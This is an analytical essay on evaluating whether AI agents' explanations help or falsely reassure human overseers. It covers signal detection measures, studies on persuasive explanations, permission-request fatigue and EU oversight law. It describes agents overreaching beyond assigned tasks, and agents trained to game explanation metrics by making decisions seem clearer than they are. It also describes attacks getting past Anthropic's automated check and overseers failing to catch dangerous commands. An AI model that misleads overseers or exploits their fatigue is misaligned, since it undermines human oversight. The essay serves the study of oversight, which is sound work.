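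Overseers must also be able to find the flaws. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and notes that people can miss these cues if the interface is poor or they have too little time. Every flaw should therefore leave some trace in the records, even if the explanation omits it.

The agent should explain the flawed proposals as it normally would. If the evaluator tells it to defend them, the experiment will measure how persuasive it can be instead of how it ordinarily behaves. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested persuasiveness in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. They gave 162 people classification tasks that were hard to check. The supposed AI answered at random, so it was right half the time, and an algorithm wrote a plausible justification for whichever answer came up. People who read the justifications switched to the AI's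 answer more often, felt more confident and trusted the AI more than people who saw only the answers. Because the answers were random, following them more often could not have made people more accurate on average.

After reading about a proposal, the overseer approves or rejects it and reports how uncertain they feel. They then estimate the probability of the main harm, answer the knowledge questions, and finally rate the explanation. The evaluator compares each decision with the mandate or the values the overseer recorded at the start.

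### Sensitivity and readiness to approve

Suppose overseers without an explanation approve 70% of sound proposals and 30% of flawed ones. With the agent's explanation, they approve 90% of sound proposals and 70% of flawed ones. They might have become worse at telling the two apart, more willing to approve any proposal, or both.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these effects. It assumes that each proposal gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is. Sound proposals make a better impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the overseer approves whenever the impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed proposals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those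 averages. It measures response bias, in this case how ready the overseer is to approve. If *H* is the share of sound proposals approved and *F* the share of flawed ones,

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.7) is 0.524 and *z*(0.9) is 1.282.

Without the explanation, *d*′ is 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05 and *c* is 0, so overseers lean neither way. With it, *d*′ falls to 1.282 − 0.524 = 0.76 and *c* moves to −0.90, a strong tendency to approve. If only the threshold had moved, overseers who approved 90% of sound proposals would have approved 59% of flawed ones instead of 70%. Most of the increase in approvals of flawed proposals therefore occurs because overseers are readier to approve, and the rest because they are worse at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

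The next table adds invented results for the other two groups and for two more measures.

| | No explanation | Agent's explanation | Placebic text | Balanced brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 70% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed proposals approved | 30% | 70% | 42% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.90 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Knowledge test | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
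| Decisional conflict (0–100) | 35 | 12 | 28 | 34 |

The placebic text made overseers more willing to approve but hardly changed their sensitivity. The agent's explanation increased approval more, and the overseers who read it also knew less and felt much more confident.

The theory assumes that impressions of sound and flawed proposals are normally distributed with equal variance, which may not be true. The evaluator should therefore report the two approval rates as well as *d*′ and *c*. Reporting accuracy alone would be worse, because it could hide a shift in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two AI systems can cause such shifts even when people perform equally well with both. It also reports that expertise doesn't protect people from this effect.

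### When flaws are rare

Most proposals from a good agent will be sound. If 5% are flawed, the approval rates above would produce these results for every 1,000 proposals.

| | No explanation | Agent's explanation | Balanced brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals rejected | 285 | 95 | 190 |
| Flawed proposals approved | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 700 | 870 | 800 |

The agent's explanation raises overseers' overall accuracy from 70% to 87%, higher than with the balanced brief, but the share of flaws they catch falls from 70% to 30%. Accuracy is misleading here because an overseer who approved everything without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

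Whether the explanation does net harm depends on what the mistakes cost. Compared with no explanation, it prevents 190 wrong rejections and lets through 20 more flaws. It therefore does net harm once a missed flaw costs more than 190/20 = 9.5 wrong rejections. In general, if *p* is the share of proposals that are flawed, the break-even cost is

[(1 − *p*) × rise in approval of sound proposals] / [*p* × rise in approval of flawed proposals].

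With the same approval rates, this threshold would be 2 if 20% of proposals were flawed and 49.5 if 1% were. The threshold also depends on what the explanation is compared with. Compared with the balanced brief, the agent's explanation prevents 95 wrong rejections but lets through 25 more flawed proposals, so it is the worse option if a missed flaw does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

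As with the skin photographs, accepting advice more readily can raise accuracy when the AI is usually right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds the same in a signal detection model when the AI is more accurate than the person, but the model counts all mistakes equally. If an agent renames files, a missed flaw may do about as much harm as a needless rejection, so the hospital might reasonably keep the explanation, but if the agent migrates medical records, a missed flaw could easily do more harm than ten needless rejections.

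### Reading the results

The table suggests how to interpret some possible results when the evaluator compares the agent's explanation with no explanation.

| Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Knowledge | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | Higher | The explanation helps overseers judge proposals |
| More | More | Lower | The explanation is falsely reassuring |
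| More | More | Unchanged | People may be reacting to the presence of text. Check whether the placebic text has the same effect |
| More | More | Higher | The test may not cover the flaws, or the argument may outweigh facts that people know |
| Fewer | Fewer | Higher | Overseers have become more cautious. Compare the cost of delays with the cost of flaws |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | People may not have read the explanation, or may have known its content already |
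| Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | Overseers may be deciding on some other basis, such as the agent's reputation |

The other measures can support or weaken each reading. If an explanation is falsely reassuring, we would expect overseers to underestimate the probability of harm, feel sure even about close choices, and make more decisions that conflict with the values they recorded beforehand. If those decisions don't conflict with the values they record afterwards, the explanation may have changed what they say matters to them.

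*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar experiment. High-school graduates judged whether a language model, DeepSeek R1, had correctly answered hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the acceptance rates with the formulas above.

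| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Measured by *d*′, the reasoning trace helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided text did, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided text really helped. The trace made people accept more correct answers without making them accept more wrong ones. People who saw the two-sided text accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a missed error does serious harm. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point difference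 from the answer-only group could easily be chance.

People found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the two-sided text and 57% for the reasoning trace, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

### A placebic control and corrupted data

In May 2026, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues reported five experiments, with 2,730 judgments in total, in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and judged forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The explanations described the data behind each forecast, but the models could also see that data when judging.

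In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 39.2% of the time with an explanation and 41.7% with the same data but no explanation. Their confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, but the explanation's own effect on confidence was not significant (p = 0.62).

The second experiment added a placebic control, an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the wrong week's, and none of these differences was significant. The real explanations significantly raised confidence compared with none, while the effect of the placebic ones was borderline (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, made the judges more confident. That may be right, but the experiment found only no significant difference between the two kinds of text,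 which does not show that they had the same effect.

Explanations also did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy when they predicted how a forecast would respond to changed inputs, or when they learned from five worked examples. In the fifth experiment, the researchers corrupted the input data for some forecasts, for example by making a household's recent winter consumption implausibly low. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution because they differ from the forecasting model's training data. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one.

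With explanations, the judges also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, 98.3% compared with 95.0%. If we count calling a forecast reliable as approval, *d*′ was about 1.1 with or without explanations, while *c* moved from −1.08 to −1.58. The explanations therefore seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, without making them noticeably worse at telling good ones from bad. Even so, the judges flagged only half as many of the corrupted forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues recommend testing explanations on unusual inputs before using them, since an explanation may do no harm in typical cases but considerable harm in unusual ones.

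These results can't show how people would react. The researchers think the effects might be larger in people, but say that studies with human readers are still needed. Based on this experiment, the hospital could add a test case in which the migration tool reads a damaged log and the agent confidently explains a plan that relies on it.

### True statements in support of a bad proposal

Checking an explanation for false statements won't always reveal whether it gives people false reassurance. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) classifies explanations by whether the AI's advice is correct and whether the explanation's facts are correct.

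| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **Advice wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

A revealing explanation helps people notice the AI's mistake. If the agent says a backup finished this morning and the overseer can see that no backup exists, the false statement alerts the overseer to the problem with the plan. The agent's original explanation of the overnight migration would be misleading at a hospital whose mandate forbids that plan, because everything it says about the tool and the backup could be true and so would not alert the overseer.

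Kayser and colleagues tested the scheme with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person assessed 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated each explanation's correctness on a seven-point scale. The researchers split the explanations at the median, so "correct" here means rated higher than about half of them.

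Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the researchers looked at wrong advice separately, they found that participants were 7.3 points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with both the explanation and a heat map. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

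Yet in a survey afterwards, participants rated written explanations highest on all five qualities. They also thought the AI that gave only heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

An evaluator could ask experts to rate the facts in the agent's explanations in the same way, then report approval for each of the four cells. High approval in the misleading cell would be the main warning sign. The evaluator also needs the audit for omissions, because an explanation can be rated factually correct while leaving out the one fact that should stop the overseer from approving.

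### Did anyone read it?

An explanation that overseers ignore may look harmless in an experiment. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, to check that people were paying attention. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

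Carelessness alone doesn't explain why 87% of participants overlooked the hidden instruction. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, and those who decided quickly did no worse than those who took longer. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they spent only about half as long on their final decision. The hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone, so the share of people who would overlook something in a harder case is probably lower than 87%. Spillner and colleagues also consider the instruction too well hidden.

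However, it is dangerous for overseers to stop reading because they agree with the agent. An overseer who already favours migrating tonight may skim the explanation and miss a sentence about the untested backup. The evaluator should therefore record which plan at least some overseers prefer before they see the agent's proposal, and check whether they read less when the agent agrees with them.

Reading time doesn't measure understanding, because long texts take longer to read whatever people learn from them. In the same experiment, people spent four times as long on their final decision with written explanations as with no explanation. Participants with no experience of AI then switched from their own answer to the AI's 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so despite the extra time they could barely tell good advice from bad.

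The main analysis should include all overseers in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they read the explanation. It then measures the effect of providing the explanation, which is what the hospital would be doing. Excluding overseers who didn't read it would make the comparison unreliable, because people who read carefully may also be more careful in general, and nobody can identify the equivalent people in the group that had nothing to read. Reading times can help explain the result. For example, if the agent's explanation and the placebic text have the same effect, it matters whether people read both or neither.

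### Questions that change behaviour

Measuring understanding can also improve it. *Evaluation of a shared decision-making strategy with online decision aids* describes a planned Dutch trial whose decision aids include a knowledge questionnaire to remind patients of the most important information. In an experiment with overseers, a question about the risk of losing records could have the same effect. An overseer who can't answer it may look for that risk in the next proposal, which could make a falsely reassuring explanation seem less harmful than it would be in ordinary work. Spillner and colleagues ask how researchers could test understanding without prompting people to read more carefully, but leave the question open.

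A partial solution is to ask the knowledge questions only after the overseer has made a final decision, and to vary how often they appear. Half of the overseers in each group could answer them after every proposal and the other half only after their last. If those questioned every time gradually approve fewer flawed proposals than the others, the questions are probably changing their behaviour. The evaluator should then use the other half to estimate the explanation's effect in normal use. The hospital might also decide to keep asking the questions, since they would be an easy way to reduce mistaken approvals.

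Recording values can prompt people in a similar way, because an overseer who has just rated data safety 9 out of 10 may focus more on it. Recording the values some days earlier or using a written mandate would reduce the problem.

### How many judgments does it take?

An evaluation would need about 21 judgments of flawed proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval of those proposals from 30% to 70%, at the usual 0.05 threshold. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 per group. If only 5% of the proposals were flawed, as in ordinary use, each group would have to judge about 7,000 proposals to see 350 flawed ones.

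These figures are based on independent judgments, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. If each overseer judges *m* flawed proposals and the correlation between their judgments is *r*, the evaluator should multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten flawed proposals each and a correlation of 0.1, the 350 judgments per group increase to 665, which requires about 67 overseers. Kayser and colleagues chose their sample size using pilot studies and simulations, which is safer than using a formula when both people and cases vary.

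Showing overseers many more flawed proposals than they would normally see reduces the total number of proposals the study needs. The evaluator can then apply the measured approval rates to the real mix of proposals, as in the 5% example. But overseers may become suspicious when half the proposals are flawed, and catch more of them than they would at work. A smaller study with 10% flawed proposals would show whether the approval rates depend heavily on the mix.

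Changes in sensitivity are harder to detect than changes in approval. An evaluator would need about 750 judgments of sound proposals and 750 of flawed ones in each group to detect the fall in *d*′ from 1.05 to 0.76. A small experiment might therefore show clearly that overseers approve more flawed proposals, but not whether they have become worse at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. The rise in flawed approvals would still be enough to raise concern if missed flaws cause serious harm.

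Calculating *d*′ separately for each overseer also causes a problem when someone rejects all four flawed proposals, because *F* is then zero and *d*′ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, the overseer's *F* becomes 0.5/5, or 10%. That study also reports "not sure" answers separately instead of treating them as yes or no. It would make sense to do the same for overseers who ask for more information before deciding.

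An evaluator who also wants to show that an explanation causes no loss of understanding needs more than a non-significant difference. Suppose readers of the agent's explanation score 2 points lower on the knowledge test than people without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 5 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the explanation could still have lowered their scores by 9 points.

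The evaluator should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, and claim "no important loss" only if the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. This is called a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also sets a limit on the other side, to rule out an important gain. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the explanation makes no difference, the evaluation needs about 250 overseers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

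Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the same idea. They treated accuracy changes of up to roughly 5 percentage points as practically no effect, and required at least a 95% probability that the true effect was that small. Their first experiment compared judges who had all the information, including the explanation, with judges who had only the basic data. The probability for that comparison was 34.8%, so it doesn't establish that the explanations had practically no effect on accuracy.

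The evaluator should also set a separate limit for each essential question, because an average drop of 5 points on a five-question test could mean that a quarter of overseers no longer know the probability of losing records. If 70% of overseers would normally answer such a question correctly, ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 1,300 people per group, and ruling out a 10-point loss would take about 330.

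## Do measures made for patients work for people who oversee AI?

Researchers developed most of these measures for patients, who face a major medical decision only a few times in their lives. An overseer of AI may approve a hundred actions in a morning, on behalf of people they will never meet. Some of the measures don't work under those conditions, and others need changes.

The closest published comparison between the two settings is by Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*. They compare AI explanations with informed consent, in which a doctor explains the benefits, risks and alternatives of a treatment before the patient accepts or refuses it. They draw five lessons:

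- Explaining has value in itself, because it respects people's ability to decide.
- An explanation can be selective, as long as it suits its audience and purpose.
- Rules about explanations need professional norms to support them.
- Ideas of what makes a good explanation will change, so the rules need regular revision.
- Bad explanations can damage trust in AI generally, so developers should offer explanations routinely instead of only after something goes wrong.

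The most important lesson for evaluation comes from the rules on informed consent. Courts at first focused more on whether doctors had disclosed the information than on whether patients understood it. Consent forms became long and legalistic, and now often serve mainly to protect the hospital. Menon and colleagues admit that they have all filled in a long consent form at the dentist without reading it. They warn that AI explanations could become a similar formality, and suggest that outside bodies ask for evidence that users understand them.

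Their position paper draws on the history of consent and the team's own discussions. They did not run an experiment, propose knowledge tests for overseers, or claim that explanations lead to better decisions. They also concede that clinical communication is "not a perfect match" for AI explanations. Informed consent depends on a relationship between doctor and patient, and is more like explaining a single output than how a whole model works. Doctors also train and correct one another in how to talk to patients, and computer scientists have nothing equivalent.

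Overseers also differ from patients in that they mostly decide for other people. Those in the patient's position are the nurses and the hospital's patients, who may never see the agent's explanation. The argument that explaining respects people's dignity therefore applies mainly to these nurses and patients. For the overseer, an explanation that doesn't improve the decision has little value.

### Where overseers differ from patients

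The table lists five differences and a possible repair for each. The repairs are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them on overseers.

| Difference | What stops working | What still works | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers decide often | A knowledge test after every decision | The same test after some decisions | Test a random sample |
| They decide for others | Comparing choices with the overseer's own ratings | Comparing choices with an outside standard | Use a written mandate |
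| They have little time | The 16-item conflict scale and long tests | One or two questions about essential facts | Save the full set for occasional studies |
| They have professional duties | Candid reports of doubt or pressure | Factual questions, with a required score | Keep conflict scores from managers |
| They gain experience | Questions about background facts they already know | Questions about this proposal | Ask what is unusual about the case |

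Time pressure affects how to interpret a low score as well as how long the test can be. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI marked badly.

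If those experts had failed a knowledge test, even a perfect explanation might not have helped. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An evaluator could test whether time is the problem by randomly giving overseers either 30 seconds or five minutes with the same explanation. If only the five-minute group passes, the hospital should change the schedule before it rewrites the explanation.

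A hospital can reasonably require the people who oversee its AI to pass a test, because oversight is their professional duty. It would be odd to require this of every patient, since doctors may adjust how much they tell patients to how much each one wants to know.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best recent figures are for software developers, whose AI agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests.

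A careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

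The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that replaces most of these requests. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

Developers' own accounts support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

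Reading an agent's permission request carefully doesn't help if the request lacks the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files. A knowledge test would show that users don't know this, but reading the request more carefully wouldn't raise their scores.

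People who see fewer requests may do better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or rejected every action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. We can't compare this rate directly with Anthropic's 13.6%, because the actions were less dangerous and someone might reasonably welcome a lounge pass. Yan also tested two designs in which people decided fewer actions themselves. Participants felt highly in control in all three designs, even though they blocked only about 40% of the seven actions in one of these two.

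Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some may reject a plan only because they want a small change, but they seem to read it. A plan is also more like a medical decision than an individual request is, since it comes up less often, matters more and usually has alternatives. The measures from medicine should therefore fit the plan for the overnight migration much better than the hundreds of commands the agent will run to carry it out.

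### Testing a sample of decisions

Suppose ten overseers each decide 100 requests a day, and a short knowledge test takes two minutes. Testing every decision would take each person more than three hours a day. Testing a random 2% would take each person about four minutes a day and produce 400 tests across the group in 20 working days. If the overseers knew the main risk in 70% of the tested cases, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same person's answers tend to be alike.

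The test should appear without warning, straight after the decision, and at any point in the working day. Testing people only at the start of a shift would miss the kind of decline Anthropic found.

A random sample would consist mostly of trivial requests, so the evaluator should test a larger share of the serious ones. For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 requests are serious. The evaluator tests 20 of these and 20 of the other 960, and finds that overseers knew the main risk in 50% of the serious cases and 90% of the rest. The simple average of 70% gives the serious cases far too much weight. Weighting each group by its real size gives 88.4%. The evaluator should also report the 50% separately, because ignorance could do the most harm in serious cases.

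Another possible fix is to have overseers make fewer, larger decisions. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always act, must ask first or could never act. Setting a rule resembles a patient's decision, and an evaluator could realistically test in full whether people understood the rule's consequences.

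But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Overall, they blocked these actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than people who had no rules and decided everything individually. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random, and the categories were very broad. A hospital's written mandate could be more precise. The result still suggests that written rules don't help much if they send every difficult case back to a tired overseer.

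Salerno and colleagues add that developers of permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to values concordance, because an evaluator who inferred an overseer's values from a thousand past approvals might mistake fatigue for an overriding preference for speed.

### When the measures become targets

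A developer could also train the agent to write explanations that score well on these measures. As with training on approval, the agent would learn whatever raises the score. Rewarding low decisional conflict would favour explanations that make a decision seem clearer than it is, and rewarding agreement with the overseer's ratings could favour explanations that change those ratings.

Knowledge scores are a safer target, but an agent trained on a fixed test may teach overseers only the answers to that test. With the five questions about the migration, it might learn to state all five answers prominently and omit everything else, including the fact that nobody has tested the backup. Such training would still help if it made the agent always state the risk of losing records, which every overseer should know. But a rising score could hide the loss of other useful information.

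An evaluator can detect this with held-out questions, which the developer never sees. Suppose training raises overseers' scores from 50% to 90% on the known questions, but only from 50% to 60% on held-out questions about the same proposals. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to what overseers have learned beyond the known questions.

Anthropic's automated check went through a comparable test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared some attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic improved it in response. Apollo then tested the improved check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied.

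Held-out questions become less reliable with reuse. If a developer tries twenty versions of an explainer and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that version may have scored best partly because it happened to suit those particular questions. People independent of the developer should therefore write the questions, choose which to use for each proposal, and replace them regularly.

Evaluators can also check outcomes. A single outcome is weak evidence that a decision was good, but when volume is high, evaluators can look at thousands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes reviewing single outputs from monitoring a system over time. If one explainer led to harm in 2% of cases and another in 4%, an evaluator would need about 1,140 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.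 An organisation whose agents change thousands of files a day could collect that many within a week. A hospital that migrates its database once in ten years would have too few cases, so it would have to rely on knowledge tests or pool its results with other hospitals.

### Can language models take the test instead?

Human test-takers are slow and expensive, so a developer might check the text by asking language models to read the explanations and answer the questions. If a capable model has only the explanation and cannot work out the risk of losing records, a hurried overseer probably can't either. The developer could also find bad questions by seeing which ones a model answers correctly without the explanation.

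The reverse doesn't follow, because a model can find a fact in the last line of a long explanation when a person would have stopped reading. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check, which is itself an AI model, blocked dangerous commands equally well however long the session lasted, while people got much worse as it went on. An evaluator who had used the model in place of people would have missed the fatigue. Lukassen and colleagues' results with model judges, described earlier, have the same limitation.

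Before relying on models, an evaluator could give the same ten or twenty explanations to models and to overseers, under realistic time pressure, and check whether both groups do best with the same ones. If they do, models could screen early drafts, though the final test would still need people. The evaluator should repeat the comparison after any training that uses the models' scores, because the agent may have learned to write explanations that help models but bore people.

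### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14 of the Act's 2024 wording, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

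These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has two dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices

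An agent that migrates a database would probably fall outside both groups, even in a hospital.

The Act also gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III. The right is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right's effect before then is unclear.

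The Act requires systems that overseers can understand and overseers who are competent, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether an overseer understood a particular proposal. The 2026 amendment also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to support its development.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain. The GDPR's safeguards cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so a doctor's involvement may weaken a patient's legal claim to an explanation, even if the doctor defers to the AI. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can afterwards state the AI's recommendation, its confidence, its main limitations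 and the alternatives. This is close to a knowledge test, and regulators could ask for something similar from overseers without changing the law's aims.

### The case against investing in explanations

A sceptic could accept all these repairs and still think the money would be better spent on checking proposals directly, which is possible for many of them. The hospital could restore the backup to a spare machine and see whether it works, instead of testing whether the overseer understood the agent's account of it. It could also rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. Developers already rely heavily on direct checks, and 73.9% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues manually review the changes an agent has made.

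The sceptic could also argue that overseers contribute too little to justify the effort. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six that it had missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If better explanations had doubled the human contribution, the total would still have been 90.1%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. A more readable explanation might strengthen that illusion.

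This argument seems right for routine commands, but it is weaker for decisions that depend on values. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, like the proposal to erase the only backup. An automated check could stop such a command, but it can't determine whether avoiding an extra 1.9% risk is worth two weeks of double work unless someone has specified what the hospital values.

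Better detection also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model reviewed the assistant's actions and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. After the referral, the outcome depended on what the participants understood and wanted.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include a hospital's patient database. The hospital could leave the agent's individual commands to an automated check, run a rehearsal and test the backup, and use the knowledge test and the mandate only for the choice between the two plans.
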